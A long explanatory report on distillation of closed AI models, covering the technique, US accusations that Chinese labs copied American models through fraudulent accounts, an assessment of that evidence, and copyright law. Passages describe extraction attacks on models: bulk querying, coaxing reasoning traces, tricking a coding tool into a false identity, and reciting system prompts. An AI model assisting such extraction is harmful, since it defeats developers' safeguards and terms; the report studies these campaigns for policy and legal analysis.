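# Copying closed AI models through their outputs: intellectual property, liability and national security

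## What it means to copy a closed model's capabilities

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model being trained the student. Companies have used the method for more than a decade, mostly to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It became a matter of law and foreign policy when US companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of using it on American models, without permission and on a large scale, from late 2024 on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out its accusations in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies responsible for signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale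 Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" but describes these particular uses of it as malicious. Others call them theft, and whether that word fits depends first on what the copier obtains.

### Weights, APIs and open models

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next word of a text. During training, another program gives the model an example, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand legal questions with good answers will adapt a general model to legal work for far less than the original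 training cost.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) on servers they control. These models are closed, which means outsiders can only send them questions and read the answers. Businesses mostly do so through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Because a program can send requests all day without a person typing, an API is useful both to customer-service departments and to people collecting training data. Developers also add safeguards against serious harm. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters on questions and answers or checks on who holds an account, run outside the model.

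An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone who downloads a student model released with open weights therefore also gets whatever it learned from its teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" and the classic form of the method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Averaging the predictions of many models gives better results than using any one of them, but running them all for every user is too expensive. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that one small model could learn what a group of models had learned. Hinton and colleagues thought people had been slow to follow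 this up because they equated a model's knowledge with its weights. They proposed treating that knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", or a pattern of which answers go with which questions. The dispute over copying rests on the fact that a second model can reproduce this pattern with different weights, and fewer of them.

A small invented example shows the mechanics. Suppose a model has to continue "The cat slept on the" and knows only three words. The teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7, "roof" 0.2 and "keyboard" 0.1. The untrained student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The training program scores the mismatch with a formula called cross-entropy:

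L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i, qᵢ is the student's, and the sum runs over all the words. With natural logarithms, the student's loss is 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20, or about 0.93. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss. The lowest possible value is about 0.80, which the student reaches when its three probabilities equal the teacher's.

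Ordinary training on a sentence that ended in "sofa" would give the student much less information. The target would be 1 for "sofa" and 0 for both other words, which wouldn't show that a roof is twice as likely as a keyboard. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier will almost never label it a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more probable than labelling it a carrot, and those tiny probabilities show how the model generalises.

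To make such small numbers count, Hinton and colleagues flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each word and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

At the normal temperature, T = 1, the teacher in the example gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 2 it gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The engineer trains the student at the same raised temperature as the teacher, then returns the student to T = 1 for use. Where the correct answers are known, the engineer can add a second term that rewards the student for getting them right. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), on a system for spotting pedestrians, defines the total loss as L = L_soft + λL_hard, where L_soft measures disagreement with the teacher, L_hard measures disagreement with the true labels, and λ sets the balance.

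Distillation worked well from the start. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then tried distillation on speech recognition, using a slightly dated version of the model behind Android voice search. A single model trained to match the averaged predictions of ten models kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging.

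### Distilling through an API

An outsider who wants to distil a closed model usually cannot see those probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers once returned them with each answer but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. The copier usually receives only text, so the procedure is simpler and cruder. The copier collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, records the answers, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. Stanford's Alpaca was an early and well-known case, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* credits it with showing that the approach was feasible.

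In the cat example, the copier would see only the word "sofa". Repeating the request would recover some of the missing information. Over a thousand requests at the normal temperature, "sofa" would come back about 700 times, "roof" 200 and "keyboard" 100, and training on all thousand answers amounts to training on the probabilities themselves. This works for a single word, but a page of text has so many possible versions that the copier can collect only a small fraction of them. Good prompts are also scarce. Libon and colleagues count an attacker's supply of distinct prompts separately from the number of requests the attacker can make, because writing a prompt that draws out useful reasoning costs much more than sending it again.

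The most useful text to collect is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. A student trained on traces learns how to break a problem down as well as what to conclude. Libon and colleagues note that students of strong reasoning models can do well on mathematics and coding tests at a fraction of the training cost. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown users summaries of the traces instead of the full text. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, one of the accused Chinese developers, tried giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind it. The reasoning a model writes in reply is new text and need not match any hidden trace, but it can still be used for training.

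In another method, the student writes its own answers to a problem, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude for this. The student's training data need only include the teacher's scores, not its sentences, which will matter to any claim that the copier reproduced a text. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj (2026) remarks that "distillation" has come to cover all of these methods, from matching the teacher's probabilities to collecting its answers to using it as a judge.

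### What passes to the student and what does not

The student acquires behaviour chiefly on the kinds of task that the copier sampled. Training on a million recorded coding sessions should improve its coding but not its medical skill. Some ability can transfer beyond the sampled tasks, however. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits they used to train a student. After they corrected a single number in the student that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for the other digits had contained information about which of them looked a bit like a 3. When they kept only the 7s and 8s, the student got only 13.2% of the test digits wrong after a similar correction. The corrections were tuned on the test itself, and both results depended on seeing the teacher's probabilities, so a copier who sees only text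 should expect less transfer.

Copying a model through its outputs does not transfer its weights. The student has its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement, and nobody could work back from them to the teacher's. The copier also doesn't get the developer's source code or training data, apart from any passages the teacher reproduces word for word. Thekinds of filters and account checks that run on the developer's servers were never part of the model, so they aren't copied either. Whether the refusals trained into the teacher carry over is a separate and partly empirical question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the large US developers share information, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that copiers can reproduce core capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures.

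A distilled copy is a student model that gets a material part of its abilities from another developer's model. The words "a material part" are needed because most student models are already capable before they are fine-tuned on a rival's answers. The fine-tuning adds to those abilities, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

### An ordinary practice

None of the parties treats distillation as wrong in itself. Anthropic says that frontier developers "routinely distill their own models" to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers sometimes authorise it, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences. Sokhansanj reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. Unauthorised distillation uses the same technical steps, but the copier violates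 the teacher model's terms of use or hides who is asking. US agencies and companies call it "adversarial" or "malicious" distillation, labels that imply wrongdoing.

American companies appear to do it to one another too. The best-known evidence is Elon Musk's testimony on April 30, 2026, in Musk v. Altman, his suit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI, Musk's AI company, had ever distilled technology from OpenAI. According to TechRound, citing The New York Times, Musk replied, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk was also asked why he would use OpenAI's models to train xAI's if OpenAI's were a danger. He answered, "It is standard practice to use other AIs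 to validate your AI."

The two answers differ slightly. Validating a model can mean only checking its work against another's, which becomes distillation only when the results feed back into training. Musk also had an incentive to present xAI's conduct as normal, and he gave no figures for any company. His admission about xAI is stronger evidence than his general claim that the practice is common, because the admission went against his own interest. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also described the practice as common, but said the industry accepts it less and less. Musk's suit was not about distillation, and a jury rejected it in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

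### Six test cases

"Copying a model" can describe very different conduct. The later sections refer back to these six cases by number.

1. An intruder breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights. The intruder can now run and alter the original model itself. No distillation takes place, and this is what "model theft" most naturally means.
2. Someone gets a closed model to give up reasoning traces that its developer hides, and trains a student on them. How often this succeeds is in dispute. Anthropic says another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, attempted it. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of distillers getting full non-public reasoning, while the NSA, CISA and FBI listed reasoning extraction among the tactics in use two months later.
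3. A developer collects ordinary answers in bulk through false accounts, perhaps by way of resellers who hide where the requests come from. Each answer is one that any customer could have received.
4. A developer collects the same answers under its own name and pays for them, but breaks terms that forbid using them to train a rival model.
5. A third party trains a student on a public dataset of chatbot answers that other people collected and posted. The third party has no account with the original developer and never agreed to its terms. There is a commercial cousin of this case, the purchase of other people's conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to stop than direct collection.
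6. A company releases a distilled copy with open weights. A stranger downloads it and fine-tunes it for some purpose of their own, without ever having sent the original model a single prompt.

### Three questions inside the word "theft"

Calling all of this theft runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the copier took something the developer owned. This is easy to argue for stolen weights (case 1), because the developer made the file and kept it secret. It is much harder to argue for ordinary answers, because the developer sent them to whoever asked. Sokhansanj argues that no existing form of intellectual property fits these answers well. When the NSA, CISA and FBI write of the extraction of "proprietary functionalities", they assume that a model's abilities belong to someone, which is disputed.

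Another question is whether the copier got access wrongfully. The copier with false accounts in case 3 and the paying customer in case 4 can collect identical text and train identical student models on it. If the law treats them differently, the reason must be the deception. In case 5, the question applies separately to two people, because whoever first gathered the answers may have broken a promise that the person who trains on them never made.

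The last question is whether harm followed, either to the developer's business or to the public. The answer can't be inferred from the other two. A company might use false accounts to collect ten million outputs, find them useless and delete them. Its access would be wrongful, but it would have done almost no damage. A rival might build an equally good model entirely by its own efforts and take half the developer's customers, and most people would call that competition. The stranger in case 6 has deceived nobody and taken nothing from the original developer's servers, but could still fine-tune the copy to help with cyberattacks.

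## The copying campaigns and how much they contributed to rival models

Almost all the American accusations are that Chinese developers gathered answers in bulk through disguised accounts, and sometimes drew out reasoning that the teacher model's developer hides (cases 2 and 3). The accusations began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025 at what looked like a very low cost. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' reasoning traces. Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that month there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. The accusations have since become more detailed and grown into a much broader claim that Chinese companies owe their progress mainly to copying.

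### Accusations and attribution

In February 2026 three American companies disclosed attempts to copy their models. Google reported an attack that had sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI described attempts to recreate its whole training pipeline. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted coding and "agentic" skills (carrying out long tasks with software tools). DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning, grading and censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so all three firms had a reason to disguise themselves.

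Anthropic says it identified who was behind the campaigns by matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

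The largest count came in a letter of June 10, 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, which Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and more in six weeks than Anthropic had counted for the other three firms together.

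In an April 23 memo to federal agency heads, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote on X that the company had distilled Fable, a recent Anthropic model, to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation. He did not explain how the government knew, as Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

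On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say Moonshot used "significant" Fable data for K3 and data from OpenAI's GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. They say Alibaba drew on Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, MiniMax on Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and StepFun on Claude and GPT-5 models for Step 4. They also say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, and tried to trick it into identifying as a MiniMax product.

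The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is much less than direction. The agencies' boldest conclusion is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, which they infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns.

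### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

The accused companies have mostly not answered. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter, Moonshot did not reply to Johnson before publication, and none of the six firms responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence is weak evidence that they copied models, since a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to say nothing whether or not it did so.

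When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the journal's news section reported that DeepSeek's researchers had told the referees R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which contain plenty of text written by other AI systems. If true, this is closer to case 5 than to case 3.

The Chinese government calls the claims "groundless", Fortune (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), said on July 27 that they "lack any actual evidence". It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them, that some already lead the world, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations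 a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The remark about American companies is true in at least one case. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, a US lab that pretrained its Inkling model independently and then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning. But K2.5 is an open model, and Sequoia describes this as a legal practice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit for their own models. The example shows that American developers find Chinese outputs useful, but it doesn't address a complaint about false accounts.

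### How far outsiders can check the record

All of the exchange counts rest on company data. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its count of 45 million exchanges. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which otherwise argues for stronger protection of the American lead, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic has described its evidence of attribution but has not published the records. It also competes with the accused firms and campaigns for export controls against China. The counts may still be right. If Anthropic properly traced accounts to individual researchers, that is strong evidence of who sent the requests, but much weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards, which Anthropic could not see.

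The advisory covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude, so the agencies had evidence beyond Anthropic's logs. That evidence may have come from the other companies' logs, from intelligence, or from both. The agencies do not explain how they reached most of their attributions.

In January 2026, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. A model learns to do this from text in which the speaker is Claude, so K2.5 almost certainly trained on some. That text could have come from disguised accounts or from transcripts other people had posted online, and a few thousand examples might be enough to cause the behavior.

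The advisory has a problem with dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

- Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash that spring
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August
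- Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, well after the agencies' own closing date

None of these models could have helped train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions under the same names through 2025, and the agencies may have meant the whole family. That would explain the list, but it weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the first V3, and models released in 2025 had no bearing on it. DeepSeek had also already said in its V3 report that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments. R1 was famous for its reasoning, but the models on the list that certainly predate it, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, do not produce reasoning traces of the kind OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking. OpenAI's o1, which did reason this way and was on sale in late 2024,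 is not on the list.

The Moonshot list also has an odd entry, GPT-oss-20b. It is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it.

The dates also pose a problem for the claim about K3 and Fable, though a different one. On June 12 the US Commerce Department restricted Fable and its sister model Mythos, and Anthropic disabled access to both worldwide. Access returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Anyone copying Fable for K3 could therefore have done so only before June 12 and for about two weeks in July.

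Two weeks is very little at that stage of a model's development. According to third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3*, after pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text), Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples, trained nine specialist versions by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to match all nine. Moonshot's engineers also call this last step distillation, but the teachers are their own models. Copied answers help mostly with the fine-tuning, which Moonshot must have finished well before July. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3.

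Fable answers from early June might still have got into K3's training data, and Moonshot could have used Fable late in development to check or grade K3's work. The agencies also list older Claude models that Moonshot had been distilling since mid-2025, which had far more time to influence K3. Moonshot may well have collected Fable data, as Kratsios said, but it is much harder to believe that Fable accounts for K3's capabilities.

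### From exchanges to training data

Even if the counts are right, they need to be converted into tokens to be compared with a training run. An exchange can be a one-line answer or a long coding session. In an earlier Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange for all four companies and compares the results with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3.

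| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Tokens, at 10,000 each | Share of a V3-sized pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.01% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 0.2% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 0.9% |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 1.9% |

The four campaigns together collected an estimated 3% or so of the tokens used in one pretraining run. Fine-tuning is a better comparison, because it uses less data and hardly anyone would pretrain on a rival's answers. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be very reasonable. Moonshot collected an estimated nearly two times as many tokens as the Olmo set, MiniMax more than six times, Alibaba fourteen times and DeepSeek less than a tenth. Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a "negligible" effect on its next model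 and guessed that a small team had done it without the rest of the company knowing much about it.

DeepSeek's own research shows that the volume of outputs used in training is a poor guide to how much they improve a model. In the R1 paper of January 2025, its researchers described fine-tuning six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, mostly worked solutions that R1 had written, and using no reinforcement learning. At 10,000 tokens a sample, that would be 8 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of V3's pretraining data. One of the fine-tuned models, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. When the researchers instead trained the same Qwen model with extensive reinforcement learning, so that it had to learn to reason well without R1's solutions, it solved only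 47.0%.

So a very small amount of the right text can greatly improve a capable student model. The 150,000 exchanges that Lambert dismissed are nearly a fifth of the number in DeepSeek's experiment, and Moonshot's 3.4 million are more than four times as many. But DeepSeek had advantages that a copier lacks, because its researchers owned the teacher model, could see all of its reasoning and threw out the bad samples. The student models were also much smaller than R1 and had a lot of room to improve. And gains are about the easiest to show in a mathematics contest, where each problem has one checkable answer.

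A large number of exchanges can also contribute very little to a rival model. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make the student worse, and that the teams behind the best open reasoning datasets have had trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, less obvious model often works better. Many exchanges never become training examples, because developers use the teacher to clean and sort data they already have, using many tokens to get a few good ones. The counts may also understate the copying, since Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service.

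The agencies' argument therefore does little to support the "critical core" finding. The scale of the copying shows that the companies wanted the data and were willing to break rules to get it, but not that their models would have been much worse without it.

### Where copied answers help

The best argument against copying having played a large role is based on how developers now train their strongest models. After fine-tuning, they run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model has to learn from its own attempts at this stage, and it needs no teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that this stage produces the real leaps in ability, and that copied answers mostly give it a better starting point. Instead of copying, developers can have the model try each problem repeatedly and fine-tune it on its own best attempts, which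 is slower but works.

DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without a head start from worked examples. Alongside R1 it trained a version called R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its score on the same mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, though it was awkward to use and sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has some interest in defending the practice, but the R1-Zero result doesn't depend on Beren's motives.

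Lambert agrees that fine-tuning on a rival's answers accounts for less of the final result as developers devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that having a model such as Fable grade the student model's attempts would cost too much and bring little benefit, and that DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader involved too few samples to matter. Lambert expects the greatest benefit when a developer enters a new field, where a first batch of good answers from a frontier model would get the student started. The example given is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

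The two critics' own points reveal a gap in this argument. Beren says the hard part of reinforcement learning is usually not the starting point but building enough varied problems that a model can't cheat on. Lambert says prompts are often the hardest thing to get, especially those that come with carefully designed environments. According to Anthropic, some of the copiers were using Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies knows whether those tasks were any good, but if they were, Claude was helping the copiers with the hardest part of the work even if they never trained on its answers.

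Distillation can also reduce a lab's need for scarce chips. A lab that pays a rival per request for training text, rather than generating it with its own model, keeps its processors free for training. Lambert, who is sceptical about the overall effect, thinks this is a large part of the attraction for Chinese companies, since getting disguised access to a model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Cheaper and faster development is a real benefit even if the company could have achieved the same result alone. Beren implicitly concedes this in suggesting that Chinese labs could hire domestic experts to write their training data, as American labs do, since the labs prefer distillation for its lower cost.

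### K3 and the capability gap

American officials cite K3 more than any other model, but much of it cannot have come from Claude. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), an announcement by engineers who adapted their software to run K3, describes a design that violated most of the assumptions built into that software. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. A standard language model compares each new word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. K3 does this fuller comparison in only 24 layers. In 69 others, it keeps a running summary that it overwrites as it reads. A copier who sees only a closed model's answers learns nothing about its layers, so Moonshot had to work out this design itself or adapt it from published research, and then get the model to train.

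On release, K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The leaderboard result alone is poor evidence of that, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus. Moonshot itself says K3's overall performance trails Fable's. The commentator Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, calls it "somewhat distilled" and puts it at least four months behind the best closed models, more likely six. Its pretraining seemed to Zvi further behind than the later stages of training. One would expect that pattern from a company that had copied answers, but also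 from one that was very good at reinforcement learning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model and shows the gap over a longer period. SCSP, reading approximate values off Epoch's chart, puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023. The gap had shrunk to about 3 points (roughly 142 to 139) by January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then widened to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable at 163 and K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points. The American frontier rose about 21 points in the year and a half after R1, so 5 points is around four months of progress at that rate, close to Zvi's lower estimate.

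These dates suggest that copying doesn't explain all of the catching-up. Most of it had happened by the time R1 came out, and the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". The gap grew during 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all distilling American models. But the chart can't show what would have happened without the campaigns. The gap might have reached 15 points instead of 9. Chinese developers may also have distilled American models before 2024 without anyone recording it. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot distinguish gains due to distillation from those due to Chinese engineering.

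The Ministry of Commerce's argument from timing has the same weakness. If a Chinese model comes out soon after an American one, as with Fable and K3, the newest American model is unlikely to have been the teacher. But the short interval is little evidence against copying from the previous American model, and MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that a company with a working pipeline can move fast.

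### What happened when access became harder

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a rival's answers, and compare the two. No accused company has published such a comparison. The next best evidence is what happens when American companies make copying harder. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month and had missed the date, citing two people familiar with the matter (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame.

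This is the first public sign that a Chinese company's schedule depended on access to American models, and it supports the American case better than the exchange counts do. But it comes from one anonymous person, who offered it as a partial explanation. Z.AI did not immediately respond. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model underlying Z.AI's latest release, and a jump of that size can go wrong for many reasons. An insider might prefer to blame American obstruction rather than problems with the training.

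The same report describes a second cause of delay, a US rule that since November 19 has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to Reuters' source, Z.AI had hoped to finish and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On that account, the distillation safeguards contributed to a delay of perhaps a month or two, and any longer delay would come from the loss of computing power. Moonshot's warning in the same report that the time between its major releases could double, from six months to a year or more, concerns only overseas computing.

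A delay of that length is about what Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had predicted. It argued that if American companies permanently shut off distillation, the labs that relied on it would suffer a temporary setback. Independent labs would suffer most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Z.AI, an independent lab, released GLM-5.4 on November 23 while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion weights and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

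## Copyright, patents and trade secrets in model outputs

Even if Alibaba and Moonshot collected every answer that Anthropic says they collected, they took Anthropic's property only if some law gave Anthropic a right in those answers or in the abilities behind them. The usual candidates are copyright, patent and trade secret law, but courts have barely addressed the question. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, Tishler (2026) reports knowing of no published decision directly on point, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about insurance quotes, legal research and aerial photographs.

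### Copyright

Copyright protects original expression, such as the wording of a novel or the code of a program. A claimant has to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. An AI developer that sues over its model's answers will probably fail to prove ownership.

In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the US Copyright Act requires a human author. It upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his own machine as the author. Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the judges didn't have to decide how much would be enough. The Copyright Office had concluded in a report two months earlier that someone who only writes prompts does not control the result closely enough to be its author, at least with the technology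 of the time. People can still own the copyright in whatever they write themselves, or in a creative arrangement of machine-made material.

On that approach, nobody owns a typical answer from Claude. Anthropic's engineers shaped the model's style by choosing its training data and rewarding some kinds of reply, but they are less directly involved in any particular sentence than the user who asked for it. Even if a court found enough human input, the developer might not be the owner. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a post on the intellectual-property blog IPKat, points out that developers usually transfer any rights in the answers to the user. When a rival collects answers through its own accounts, false or genuine (cases 3 and 4), the rival is that user. Some terms make the transfer conditional on obeying the rest of the contract, but this doesn't help the developer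 much if there was no copyright to transfer.

Copyright also doesn't cover ideas or methods, and methods are mostly what a copier wants. Judge Brasher (2024) showed how courts filter out unprotected material in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, a dispute between sellers of life-insurance quotes. Before comparing two programs, a court removes everything that copyright doesn't protect. The variable name "BirthYear" was too obvious to be original, and running the two words together with capitals was an industry habit. Round selection buttons weren't protected either, because there are so few ways to let someone pick a single option from a list that a copyright in the buttons would amount to a copyright in the idea. Lawyers call this problem merger.

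Much of what a coding model writes would fail the same test, because programmers tend to solve common problems in standard ways. A student model that learns to check the units before starting a physics problem has learned a method, which copyright does not protect. A copier who uses the teacher only as a grader may not copy any of its sentences.

There are a few exceptions. Many developers write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's question. A person who tricks the model into reciting it has copied human writing. If the teacher repeats a page of a novel, the copier has copied that too, but the claim would belong to the novelist, not the developer. Someone who steals a developer's files (case 1) may get source code, which copyright clearly protects. Whether copyright also protects weights is less certain, because a training program set the numbers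 and no person chose them individually.

### Fair use and the developers' own training

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have defended their own training on books and articles as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Jenkins laughed at Anthropic's complaint about distillation because it closely resembled authors' complaints about Anthropic.

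Anthropic can consistently argue that training on a lawfully bought book is fair use and that a rival who opened thousands of false accounts to collect its model's answers committed some other wrong. These positions conflict less in law than in public relations, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and a copier doesn't need a defence if the answers have no copyright. If a court held that model answers were copyrightable, a developer that relied on fair use for its own training would have to explain why training a rival model on its answers was not fair use.

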